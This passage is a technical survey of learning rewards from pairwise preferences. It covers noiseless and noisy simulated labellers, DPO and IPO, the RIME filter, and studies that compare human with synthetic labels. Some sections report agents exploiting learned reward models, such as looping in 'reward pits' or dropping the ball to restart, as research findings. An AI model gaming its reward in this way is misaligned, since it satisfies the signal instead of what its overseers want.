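Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in practice, in grid worlds where an episode could end early. A learner that assumed return-based preferences performed extremely badly unless the researchers added a workaround. This happened with both human and synthetic labels, so replacing the synthetic labeller with people would not have fixed it.

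One solution is to give every episode the same length. The shift then adds the same amount to every possible episode, so it cannot change which is best. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often fix the length.

Another solution is to compare segments of different lengths. If one segment has five steps and the other two, adding 2 points per step changes the difference between their total rewards by 6, which the labels can reveal. Skalse and colleagues' general result allows such comparisons, so it is consistent with the failure Knox and colleagues found with segments of equal length. Regret-based labels avoid the problem because a shift that changes the best action also changes the regrets.

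Labels on single steps also cannot reveal the discount factor, which is the share of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. If an agent can choose between 1 point now and 3 points two steps later, waiting is better only if the discount factor is above about 58 per cent. Comparisons of single steps show that 3 points are better than 1, and with noise they also show by how much, but they contain no information about delay.

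### Unbounded scores from error-free labels

Error-free labels also cause a problem when fitting the reward model. If every label favours segment A over segment B, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, to 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and never reaches a minimum. Occasional labels for B would limit the gap, but an idealised labeller never gives any, so training keeps widening the gap until it ends or something else, such as a penalty on large scores, stops the growth.

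This stopping mechanism then determines the magnitudes that the labels left open. Suppose a learner fits scores to the win, the safe payment and the loss, with a penalty on the square of each score. If the data contain as many labels comparing the win with the safe payment as comparing the safe payment with the loss, the fitted scores for the win and the loss are equally far from the score for the safe payment. The gamble then appears to break even exactly, whatever the true prize. If there are more labels comparing the win with the safe payment, the gap between those two scores grows and the gamble appears worthwhile. The agent's decision therefore depends on how often each pair was labelled, not on the prize.

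In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that minimising the cross-entropy loss finds the Bradley-Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the labeller's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the labeller follows a Bradley-Terry model, a sufficiently flexible learner with enough data recovers the labeller's probabilities exactly, whatever the weights. Otherwise, the mix of pairs matters, because the learner has to compromise and fits frequent pairs better than rare ones.

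An error-free labeller does not follow the Bradley-Terry model for any finite scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model applies only if we can assign each option a positive number so that the odds of preferring one option to another equal the ratio of their numbers. An error-free labeller's odds of preferring the better option are infinite, which no ratio of finite positive numbers can equal.

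The problem also affects language models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without fitting a separate reward model but still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO includes a penalty meant to keep the trained model close to its starting point. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes how this penalty can fail when the data contain one label per pair. One answer has won every recorded comparison, so its estimated chance of winning is 100 per cent. The implied reward gap is then infinite, and the trained model gives the losing answer a probability of zero however strong the penalty is. Human labels can cause this too, because a single choice per pair also produces an estimate of 100 per cent.

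*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) analysed such weaknesses and proposed a method, now known as identity preference optimisation (IPO), that does not rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. IPO sets a finite target for how far training should favour the preferred answer. If k is the strength of the penalty, the target is a change of 1/(2k) in the log-odds between the two answers. At k = 0.1 the target is 5, so the odds in favour of the preferred answer grow by a factor of about 148 and then stop. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey of these methods, reports that a small synthetic experiment showed that DPO can overfit in this way and that IPO could avoid it.

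IPO keeps the gap from growing without limit, but it doesn't recover how strong each preference is. For a pair with a single label, the target gap is the same whether the preferred answer is slightly or far better.

### When the learner's model of the mistakes is wrong

Noise helps only if the learner's model of it is roughly right, though the model need not be exact. In the gamble, suppose a labeller follows the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 0.1 but also presses the wrong button on one comparison in ten. A learner that doesn't know about these mistakes estimates a prize of 10.93 when the truth is 11, and 9.05 when it is 9. Both estimates are close enough to lead to the right decision.

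If slips are the labeller's only mistakes, they carry no information about magnitude. The labeller then gets each pair right nine times in ten, so the two log-odds are equal and the learner estimates the prize at 10 whatever its true value.

The result is worse when a labeller has trouble telling the win from the safe payment because the two clips look alike. If the prize is 11 and the labeller prefers the win 65 per cent of the time instead of 75, the learner estimates the prize at 6.2 and wrongly plays safe. More labels of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

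A researcher can sometimes detect such an error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of preferring the win to the loss must equal the odds of preferring the win to the safe payment multiplied by the odds of preferring the safe payment to the loss. For this labeller the product is about 5 to 1. If the labeller can easily tell a win from a loss, the observed odds of preferring the win to the loss would be about 8 to 1, and the mismatch would show that the model is wrong.

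Most of the theory on incorrect models of human behaviour concerns learning from demonstrations, so it applies to comparisons only by analogy. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically irrational person as merely noisy could be worse than keeping one's initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small nearby reward because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes ordinary noise concludes that the distant reward cannot be worth much more. In many of their simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality did much better than one that assumed noise, even if it had the degree of irrationality wrong.

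*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the human model can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, the paper constructs a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This person is highly artificial, however, because they deviate from the model at precisely the actions in the data.

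Their positive result excludes such abrupt deviations by assuming that the probability of each action changes smoothly with the reward, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the human model, so halving the model's error halves the bound. The assumption can fail even in simple navigation tasks.

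Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then had a learner infer the pad's position from the program's behaviour. The learner's estimate steadily improved as its model of the pilot changed from near-perfect to something closer to the imitation, with no sign of a small model error causing a disastrous result. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, far fewer than a reward model for a realistic task would.

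These results are compatible with the warning from Chan and colleagues. A bound proportional to the model's error gives only a weak guarantee when the error is large, and mistaking short-sightedness for random noise is a large error.

People may also change while the learner observes them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning to pursue it. They prove guarantees for some combinations of algorithm and assumptions about how the person improves, and show that guarantees are impossible for others.

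Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) deal with comparisons directly in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. They asked what happens if the labeller judges by regret but the learner assumes return. They illustrate the difference with a grid world in which every step gives a reward of −1. Walking two steps towards the goal and two steps away both have a return of −2. The first has a regret of 0, but the second has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back.

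A learner that assumes that preferences depend on return will learn from such labels an approximation of each action's negative regret, rather than the reward, and then treat it as the reward. If the approximation were exact, an agent that maximised the total would still behave optimally, because the best action in every situation would score 0 and all others would score less.

Approximation errors can do harm. If the best action in some situations scores slightly above 0, an agent may be able to collect points endlessly by going round in a loop. Knox and colleagues found that the wrong assumption was not particularly harmful once they dealt with this problem. They suggest this is a reason why methods that assume return often work well with people.

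## Simulations that add human faults to the idealised labeller

In theory, a labeller's mistakes can inform a learner or mislead it, depending on their form. To test this, researchers add a fault to the idealised labeller, train an agent on its labels and score the agent on the target reward. Researchers can choose the kind of fault and its rate, which they could not do with people. Lee and colleagues built six simulated labellers for B-Pref in 2021, five of them faulty, and researchers were still using them in 2026.

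### The SimTeacher algorithm

All six labellers are settings of one program, SimTeacher. It receives two segments and goes through four steps:

1. It adds up the target reward over each segment. If neither return reaches a skip threshold, it discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows the wanted behaviour.
2. If the two returns differ by less than a tie threshold, it declares a tie.
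3. Otherwise, it draws a preference at random, with probabilities that depend on the rationality constant β and a discount factor γ.
4. With probability ε, it reverses that preference, which imitates an accidental wrong answer.

Step 3 uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum W in place of the return:

W = sum over t from 1 to H of γ^(H−t) · r_t

Here H is the number of steps in the segment and r_t is the target reward at step t. If γ is 1, W is the return. If γ is 0.9, the last step counts in full, the one before it counts 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. Segments in B-Pref's walking tasks last 50 steps, so the final seven carry more than half the total weight. This setting simulates a rater who mostly remembers the end of a clip.

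Suppose segment A has rewards of 4, 1, 0 and 0, for a return of 5, and segment B has rewards of 0, 0, 2 and 2, for a return of 4. The six labellers differ from one another in a single setting each:

| Labeller | Departure from the idealised labeller | Answer for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | A |
| Stoc (stochastic) | β = 1 | A 73% of the time |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A 90% of the time |
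| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B |
| Equal | tie threshold above 0 | a tie if the threshold exceeds 1, otherwise A |
| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | no label if the threshold exceeds 5, otherwise A |

Myopic prefers B because A's weighted sum is 3.73 (4 × 0.729 + 1 × 0.81), while B's is 3.80 (2 × 0.9 + 2 × 1). The paper's supplement lists Mistake's error rate as 0, but the main text and Lee and colleagues' published code both have 0.1.

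According to *Residual Reward Models* (2025), Stoc errs on close comparisons, while Mistake errs on easy and hard ones alike. If A's return were 10 instead of 5, Stoc would choose A 99.8 per cent of the time, but Mistake would still choose it only 90 per cent.

Rewards have different scales in different tasks, so a fixed threshold would be strict in one and lax in another. Lee and colleagues therefore set both thresholds at a tenth of the agent's current average total reward over a stretch as long as the segment, so the thresholds rise as the agent improves. For the example pair, Equal declares a tie once the agent averages more than 10 points per four steps, and Skip discards the pair once the agent averages more than 50.

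Lee and colleagues did not adjust β in the same way. If all the rewards in the example were ten times larger, Stoc would almost never err, and if they were ten times smaller, it would choose A only 52 per cent of the time. The same β can therefore produce few errors in one task and many in another, which makes Stoc's results hard to compare across tasks.

### Results with PEBBLE and PrefPPO

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, with all six labellers. PrefPPO is their updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE first trains the agent to visit as many different situations as possible, and rescores all past experience whenever the reward model changes. The four tasks were walking on two legs (Walker), walking on four legs (Quadruped), pressing a button with a robot arm, and sweeping an object into place with a robot arm. For each combination, the researchers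 averaged the middle half of the ten results to keep a few very good or very bad runs from skewing the average.

PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most conditions, with large gains on the robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip labellers, which never prefer the worse segment, and often did badly with Mistake and Stoc.

The paper presents these results as graphs, but later work indicates their rough size. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that PEBBLE's average return on Walker was 877 with Oracle, 749 when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong and 431 when 30 per cent were. On the button task, the agent's success rate fell from 100 per cent to 93 and then to 22. The runs with 30 per cent errors also used twice as many labels as those with 10 per cent.

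On Quadruped, the harder walking task, Lee and colleagues found that Equal and Skip produced better agents than Oracle. In later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, PEBBLE also scored higher on average with Equal (743) and Skip (776) than with Oracle (620). Each average comes from five runs, and the Oracle runs had a standard deviation of 194, so the differences could be due to chance. The order was reversed for MRN, a later algorithm that builds on PEBBLE, which scored 683 with Oracle, 667 with Equal and 653 with Skip.

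If ties do help, they may do so by pulling the scores of two nearly equal segments together, while Oracle's labels keep pushing them apart. This would not explain the result for Skip, because the algorithm discards pairs with low returns, however different the two segments are, although Lee and colleagues describe Skip in their results as leaving out similar behaviours.

They also used the Equal labeller to compare rules for selecting pairs, with a budget of 2,000 queries on Quadruped. Rules that chose the pairs the reward model was most uncertain about received more ties than the alternatives, but still produced better agents. Experiments with Oracle alone would not have shown this, because Oracle almost never declares a tie in a task with dense rewards.

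### Wrong labels in Atari games

A simulated labeller with faults can also help explain results from people. If an agent trained on human labels does badly, the raters may have made mistakes, or they may have wanted something other than a high game score. A program that reads the game's reward and makes mistakes at a chosen rate isolates the effect of the mistakes.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran this experiment on nine games. Their agents first imitated an expert player and then learned from 6,800 labels. The researchers estimated that their human annotators mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of pairs. When the simulated labeller made mistakes at those rates, performance suffered little in most games but considerably in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Such mistakes could therefore explain part of the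 poor result with human labels in that game, but probably not the poor results in Breakout and Pong.

The Atari agents may have tolerated wrong labels better than the agents in B-Pref partly because they also learned from demonstrations and had more labels than the agents in B-Pref's walking tasks. The formula for fitting the reward model also differed. Ibarz and colleagues kept a correction from Christiano and colleagues that treats one answer in ten as random. Half of random answers are right by luck, so the correction assumes that about 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, which is close to the rate they observed. PEBBLE and PrefPPO used the formula without this correction.

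With the correction, a label that strongly contradicts the model has little effect. If the model's sum for A is 5 higher than its sum for B and the label wrongly marks B as preferred, the slope of the loss is 0.11 instead of 0.99.

Lee and colleagues tried a similar correction with the Mistake labeller on Walker, but they softened the label instead of the prediction, using 0.95 in place of 1 and 0.05 in place of 0. The slope in the example is then still 0.94, so the wrong label has nearly as much effect as before. Lee and colleagues found only marginal gains. When Cheng and colleagues tried the same technique with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, the return on Walker was 425, compared with 431 without it. Because both studies softened the label, their results don't show that the correction used in the Atari experiments is ineffective.

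### Filtering out wrong labels

Cheng and colleagues propose RIME, a method for identifying and removing wrong labels. It relies on the finding that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. A label is therefore suspect if the reward model assigns it a very low probability.

Suppose the loss on correct labels never exceeds 0.1. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least exp(−0.1), or 0.905, which leaves at most 0.095 for the wrong answer. A reversed label must therefore have a loss of at least −ln 0.095, or 2.35. Cheng and colleagues derive their threshold this way and add a margin, because correct labels for new behaviour can also have a high loss. The margin shrinks during training.

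At each update, RIME sorts the labels by their loss:

- It trains on labels below the threshold.
- It reverses labels with a loss above 6.9, to which the model gives a probability of less than one in a thousand, and trains on the reversed version.
- It leaves out the labels in between.

RIME filters labels using its reward model, so if the model is wrong about some behaviour, RIME may discard the correct labels that would have fixed the error. To reduce this risk at the start, Cheng and colleagues first train the reward model to predict the bonus the agent receives in pre-training for visiting new situations.

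RIME was tested with the Mistake labeller on six tasks, at five error rates up to 30 per cent, with ten runs each. Its average return across the error rates was 838 on Walker and 416 on Quadruped, compared with 692 and 209 for PEBBLE. On the button task, RIME's success rate was 86 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for PEBBLE. The two methods performed equally well on Cheetah, a running task.

RIME still needs more labels as the error rate rises. With 500 labels on Walker, its return was 909 when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, 806 at 20 per cent and 493 at 30 per cent. Doubling the labels to 1,000 raised the return at 30 per cent to 741.

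The experiments also show that wrong labels can change which algorithm looks best. MRN did as well as PEBBLE or better with Oracle on all four tasks for which Cheng and colleagues report both conditions, but worse with Mistake:

| Task | PEBBLE, Oracle | MRN, Oracle | PEBBLE, Mistake | MRN, Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 877 | 914 | 692 | 537 |
| Quadruped (return) | 620 | 683 | 209 | 140 |
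| Button (success) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 43% |
| Hammer (success) | 37% | 67% | 26% | 6% |

The Mistake columns give averages over the five error rates. Results varied widely between runs, so no single row is strong evidence, but the same reversal appears in three of them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods designed to learn from fewer labels depend too heavily on the quality of those labels. This makes sense, since wrong labels do more damage when a method relies more on each label.

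RIME has also been tested with five students who had no background in robotics. They labelled clips of the hopping robot to teach it backflips. Cheng and colleagues trained both RIME and PEBBLE on 100 labels, and RIME did much better, producing consecutive backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task, about four times Mistake's error rate in B-Pref. Some of these disagreements may be differences of opinion about what makes a good backflip rather than errors.

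### Errors that depend on the behaviour

The Mistake labeller picks the labels to reverse at random, but people are more likely to err on some pairs than on others. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das made the chance of an error depend on the segments and tested RIME with the resulting labels. In their main variants, the errors fall on:

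- pairs of similar segments, with similarity measured either on the raw data or on a compressed representation that a neural network has learned;
- pairs that differ greatly in torque, since large torques can make a robot look unstable;
- pairs about which the current reward model is least certain;
- pairs that score highly on a mix of uncertainty and one of the other criteria.

They used error rates of 10 to 40 per cent on three tasks, with five runs each. The table gives RIME's average return for five of the conditions when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong:

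| Where the errors fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar segments | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Large difference in torque | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Reward model uncertain | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar segments, model uncertain | 369 | 295 | 156 |

On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, all four kinds of concentrated error did more harm than the same number of random errors. On Walker, none did more harm and most did less. At an error rate of 10 per cent, concentrated errors led to a lower return than random errors in 20 of the 24 combinations of task and error type, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

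An error on two similar segments may do little harm because their returns are usually close too. Errors on pairs where the reward model's prediction is uncertain are harder for RIME to catch, because the label doesn't contradict a confident prediction. This condition shows where the filter is weak. But a person doesn't know which pairs these are, so the condition resembles human error only to the extent that people find the same pairs difficult.

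Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other algorithms that have no filter. RIME failed to come first in 94 per cent of the comparisons on HalfCheetah, 63 per cent on Walker and 56 per cent on Quadruped. An algorithm picked at random from the four would fail to come first 75 per cent of the time, so RIME did much worse than chance on HalfCheetah and somewhat better on the other two tasks. Its advantage over PEBBLE with random errors therefore does not reliably predict how it will do with other kinds of error.

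They also used vision-language models as labellers, to see which pairs a judge without access to the reward would get wrong. In a task about balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model mislabelled 46 per cent of the pairs, mostly when the two images looked alike. The agent trained on these labels still learned the task fairly well, with a return of −201, whereas with the same share of random errors it failed completely, with a return of −2,237. The error rate alone is thus a poor measure of how useful a set of labels is.

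Designers of newer methods still concentrate on random errors. Li and colleagues describe TREND, a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues that trains three reward models to select trustworthy labels for one another. It withstands error rates of up to 40 per cent but also needs demonstrations of the task. Li and colleagues did not test it on their own error types because its code was not public.

### Simulated labellers with different goals

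The labellers described so far all share one target reward. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 users, each with their own weights for three qualities of a robot's behaviour, such as energy efficiency, posture and a regular gait. Users rate single segments instead of comparing two, and they rate a segment as good if its weighted score exceeds 0.5 and bad otherwise.

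Suppose a segment scores 0.8 for efficiency and 0.3 for posture. A user who cares only about efficiency rates it good, and one who cares only about posture rates it bad. Neither has made a mistake, but if a reward model is trained on both sets of labels, they conflict just as they would if one user had made one. Kim and colleagues propose a method that sorts users into groups with similar preferences and trains one agent per group.

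To make the simulated users more realistic, the researchers drew one of B-Pref's five faults at random for each label, which altered 16 per cent of the labels in one condition and 28 per cent in another. With 50 or 100 labels per user, dividing the users into three or five groups served them better than using a single agent for everyone or a separate agent for each user, and this advantage largely persisted when the faults were added. The researchers left tests with real preferences to future work.

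Every simulated user had the same faults, so none was more careful than another. In a real crowd, some people may be careful while others guess. If two of five raters are right 95 per cent of the time and the other three guess, the majority is right only 84 per cent of the time, so a learner would do better to rely on one careful rater. A simulation in which everyone is equally reliable cannot test whether a method would find that rater.

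### Mistakes about a known target

These labellers all start from a target reward and then distort it. If a researcher asked Stoc about the example pair 101 times, the majority answer would almost certainly be A, the better segment, and the same is true of Mistake. Myopic would choose B every time, but only because it weights the same rewards differently. When people make errors, there may be no correct answer of this kind for them to depart from. For example, the annotator for Montezuma's Revenge penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and adding random errors to labels based on the game score would not reproduce that preference, however frequent the errors were.

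Lee and colleagues added one fault at a time so that they could attribute any loss to it. They acknowledge that no single fault may match real human behaviour and note that the faults are easy to combine. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1 together, for instance, the labeller would choose A in the example 68 per cent of the time. But a researcher would need data from people to know which combination to use. The settings also stay fixed throughout training, whereas a rater who tires during a session might both slip more often and pay less attention.

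The random errors are also independent of one another, so they tend to average out. A rater who has misunderstood the instructions makes consistent errors, which the reward model learns. RIME's filter would not help, because it removes labels that contradict the model's predictions, and these labels would match them.

Such simulations are a sound way to measure how a specified fault affects an algorithm when everything else stays the same. They can show whether a component such as RIME's filter works against the fault it was built for, which is impossible to test with an idealised labeller. They can also rule out an explanation, as in the Atari experiments.

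Predicting results with people is harder. Cheng and colleagues argue that an algorithm that does well with several simulated labellers will probably do well with people, although they also call for fault models closer to real human errors. Their argument is weakened by the fact that the ranking of algorithms changed with the type of fault. MRN fell behind PEBBLE when the labels contained random errors, and RIME often lost its lead when the errors depended on the behaviour. Failure in simulation does not prove that an algorithm will fail with people either. The pole-balancing agent learned nothing useful from labels with 46 per cent random errors, but it coped with the same error rate when the errors fell on pairs that looked alike. Researchers therefore need labels from people to find out which mistakes they make on a task and which simulated result applies to it.

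## Experiments that train the same agent with people and with the idealised labeller

Researchers can test whether results obtained with an idealised labeller hold for people by training an agent twice on the same task with the same algorithm, once with labels from people and once with labels from the idealised labeller. Three studies published between 2017 and 2024 did this in video games and simulated robot tasks. The agents trained with human labels usually performed about as well as the others and sometimes better, but they did much worse on a few tasks. All three studies scored both agents on the target reward, which the idealised labeller also uses to choose its labels, so the scoring was not neutral.

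### Fifteen tasks in 2017

Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with synthetic labels from an idealised labeller on eight robot tasks and seven Atari games. For each robot task, they trained some agents on 700 human labels and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels. If an agent with 700 human labels did only as well as one with 350 synthetic labels, for example, the human labels were half as efficient as the synthetic ones. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient on every robot task but one, where they did better.

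For each Atari game, people answered 5,500 queries. On most games, the agent trained on their answers did about as well as one trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. It often matched an agent trained on 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels, which would make each human label worth about 0.6 synthetic ones.

Based on these ratios, a researcher could run an algorithm with the idealised labeller and assume that people would need up to twice as many labels for the same result, but this would have been a poor guide on three of the fifteen tasks.

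On Ant, a four-legged robot that should run to the right, human labels did significantly better than synthetic ones. The contractors were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and to compare speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The target reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful to the agent. The experiment therefore changed the criterion as well as the labeller. The humans' advantage seems to come from this instruction, and a program that followed the same rule might have done equally well.

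In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it has little chance to discover that overtaking is rewarded. The human raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback did better than one trained by the same reinforcement learning algorithm directly on the game's reward. The raters' judgements resemble the regret-based judgements that Knox and colleagues describe, because they give credit for a good action before it earns a reward in the game.

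The agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level of Q\*bert, a game in which the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them. This may be because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge.

Each of these human results comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. If the agent trained on human labels did better or failed on one task, that may be luck. Repeating the human runs would not have been very expensive, since Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about 36 dollars of labour at the US minimum wage. An author also gave the labels instead of the contractors on two of the robot tasks. The pattern across all fifteen tasks is more reliable than the result on any one of them.

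### Four causes of failure

Ibarz and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2018 on nine Atari games, six of which were also in the earlier study. After the agents had imitated an expert player, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning supplied either the full set of 6,800 labels or half as many. The researchers estimated labelling time at 750 labels an hour, or about nine hours for the full set.

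Human labels did better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as well in most of the other games. The general pattern was much the same as in 2017, but human labels no longer did better in Enduro or clearly worse in Q\*bert.

The change of algorithm probably explains the Enduro result. With synthetic labels and no demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored about 1,600 points in that game, while the 2017 agent had scored 0. The human raters in 2017 had made up for the algorithm's poor exploration, and the new algorithm worked without them. The difference between human and synthetic labels therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and a ratio measured with one algorithm may not hold for another.

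Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes when an agent scores badly:

1. The reward model does not fit the labels.
2. The agent does not manage to collect the reward that the model offers.
3. The labeller marks the wrong clip as better.
4. The labeller wants something other than a high game score.

The first two can happen with any labeller. The last two cannot happen with the idealised labeller.

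To look for the first cause, the researchers plotted the learned reward against the game score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the learned reward is the game score on a different scale, the points lie on a straight line. Reward models trained on synthetic labels came reasonably close to this in most games, so the network could represent the score. When a reward model trained on human labels strayed much further from the line, the labellers had probably made mistakes or had a goal other than the score. The simulated mistakes described in the previous section suggest a different goal in Pong and Breakout, and both mistakes and a different goal in Montezuma's Revenge.

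In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The ball is easy to hit just after a restart, so dropping it and starting again was sometimes worthwhile for the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator's penalty for dying made the agent passive. Presumably the annotators wanted neither behaviour. They added a preference of their own to the task, and the agent satisfied it in a way they had not foreseen.

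Some differences between the human and synthetic labels did little harm. In Q\*bert, the synthetic labels captured whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a short clip, and the human labels did not. Over 1,000 steps, both reward models still followed the score well. In Enduro, the synthetic labeller distinguished between clips that differed by a single point, but the reward model mostly failed to learn these distinctions, and its loss stayed at more than four times the lowest possible value. The agent played well without most of these distinctions because the model had learned to recognise important events such as crashes.

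### Why encouragement trapped the agent

In Montezuma's Revenge, a character must get past many dangers before it scores anything. People could have an advantage here because they can see that the character is on the right track while the score is still zero. Ibarz and colleagues found that the annotator did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but these labels produced what they call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

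The set-up suggests how this could happen. Suppose the annotator prefers clips in which the character walks towards a ladder, and the reward model learns to give 1 point for each step towards it and 0 for any other step. A character that takes five steps to the ladder and climbs it earns 5 points on the way, while one that paces back and forth in front of it earns 500 points in 1,000 steps, because every second step is towards the ladder. The reward model's input is only the last few frames of the game, so the reward can't depend on how often the character has already made the same approach. The annotator would also have trouble noticing the repetition, because each clip lasts 1.7 seconds and the instructions were to judge only what happens in it.

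Encouraging a behaviour is less risky if the behaviour stays useful however often the agent repeats it. A robot has to stay upright for as long as it runs and a racing car always has another car to catch, whereas walking towards a ladder is useful only once.

The idealised labeller doesn't create such pits, because it gives no credit for a promising direction. But it also gives little guidance when points are rare. Without demonstrations, agents trained on synthetic labels made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, which both demand a lot of exploration. Ibarz and colleagues found that people could guide exploration better with demonstrations than with preferences. A demonstration shows the whole route, while a preference only shows which of two clips looks better.

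### Fifty raters for every pair

Metcalf and colleagues designed their 2024 study to test the idealised labeller itself, whereas the two earlier teams mainly wanted to show that a new method worked. They used three tasks, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to stand, walk or run. For each task, they trained one set of agents on human labels, one on synthetic labels and one directly on the target reward.

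Every agent trained for 500,000 steps. It spent the first 10,000 acting at random and exploring, with no information about the task. Ten rounds of labelling followed, 20,000 steps apart, with the last at step 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could choose either clip, call the two equal or say they could not tell. The most common answer became the label, but the researchers dropped the pair if that answer was "cannot tell". They trained the reward model on 100 of the remaining pairs.

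In total, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements. This is far more human data than in the earlier studies, and most projects wouldn't have data of this kind. A vote among 50 people removes most individual slips. If each person picks the better clip 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority picks it about 90 per cent of the time. A project with one rater per pair would have noisier labels. Voting does not remove a preference or a misunderstanding that most of the raters share. The crowd therefore makes few mistakes of the third of the four kinds, but it may still want something other than what the target reward measures.

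The table gives returns averaged over ten runs and normalised against those of agents trained on the target reward for the same length of time. The ten human-trained runs used different random samples of 100 labels from each round, but all the labels came from the same crowd, so the runs do not show how much a different crowd would have changed the results.

| When measured | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
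|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to step 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average from step 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on human labels and agents trained on synthetic labels did almost equally well on average until the last round of labels. After that, the synthetic-label agents did better on all three tasks. The human-label agents reached 88 per cent of the synthetic-label agents' performance in walking and running but only 64 per cent in standing, which is the easiest task for an agent trained on the target reward.

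Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the crowd could not guide the agents as well as the program once the agents' behaviour resembled the target. But labelling stopped at step 190,000, and for the remaining 310,000 steps, more than 60 per cent of the training, the agents relied on a fixed reward model. The results show that the human labels produced a reward model less suited to the later behaviour, but not that people would have judged that behaviour badly.

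Ibarz and colleagues provide independent evidence that it matters when labelling stops. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse because they learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model, and there were no new labels to correct them. This exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. A few more rounds of labelling in the Metcalf study might have narrowed the difference between people and the idealised labeller, or shown that people could not improve the agents any further.

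Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using synthetic labellers to develop algorithms and test their components. The near equality up to step 190,000 gives this some support, since performance with the idealised labeller was a fairly good guide to performance with people during that period. But choosing between algorithms requires predicting how they would rank with people, and the study trained only one preference-learning algorithm. The earlier studies don't test such a ranking either, because Christiano and colleagues used human labels only with their full algorithm, and Ibarz and colleagues used them in only one of their set-ups.

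### How much of an early lead people had

According to the study's abstract, agents do better with human labels at the start of training and with synthetic labels at the end. The claim about the start is based on the comparison after the first round, which is the fairest in the study because both labellers judged identical pairs. From the second round on, the labellers judged different clips, because the agents had learned from different labels and so behaved differently.

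The researchers measured this early lead only 20,000 steps after the labels arrived. A lead of 0.12 that lasted 20,000 steps would raise an average over 190,000 steps by just 0.01, so the near-equal averages are compatible with a short lead but not with one that lasted most of the labelling period.

The normalised returns from this stage also overstate how much the agents had learned. They are measured relative to the agent trained on the target reward, which had barely begun to learn, and running takes longer to learn than standing. If that agent scored 40 points at running early on and 600 later, an early normalised return of 1.01 would equal about 40 points, while the human-trained agent's later return of 0.53 would equal 318.

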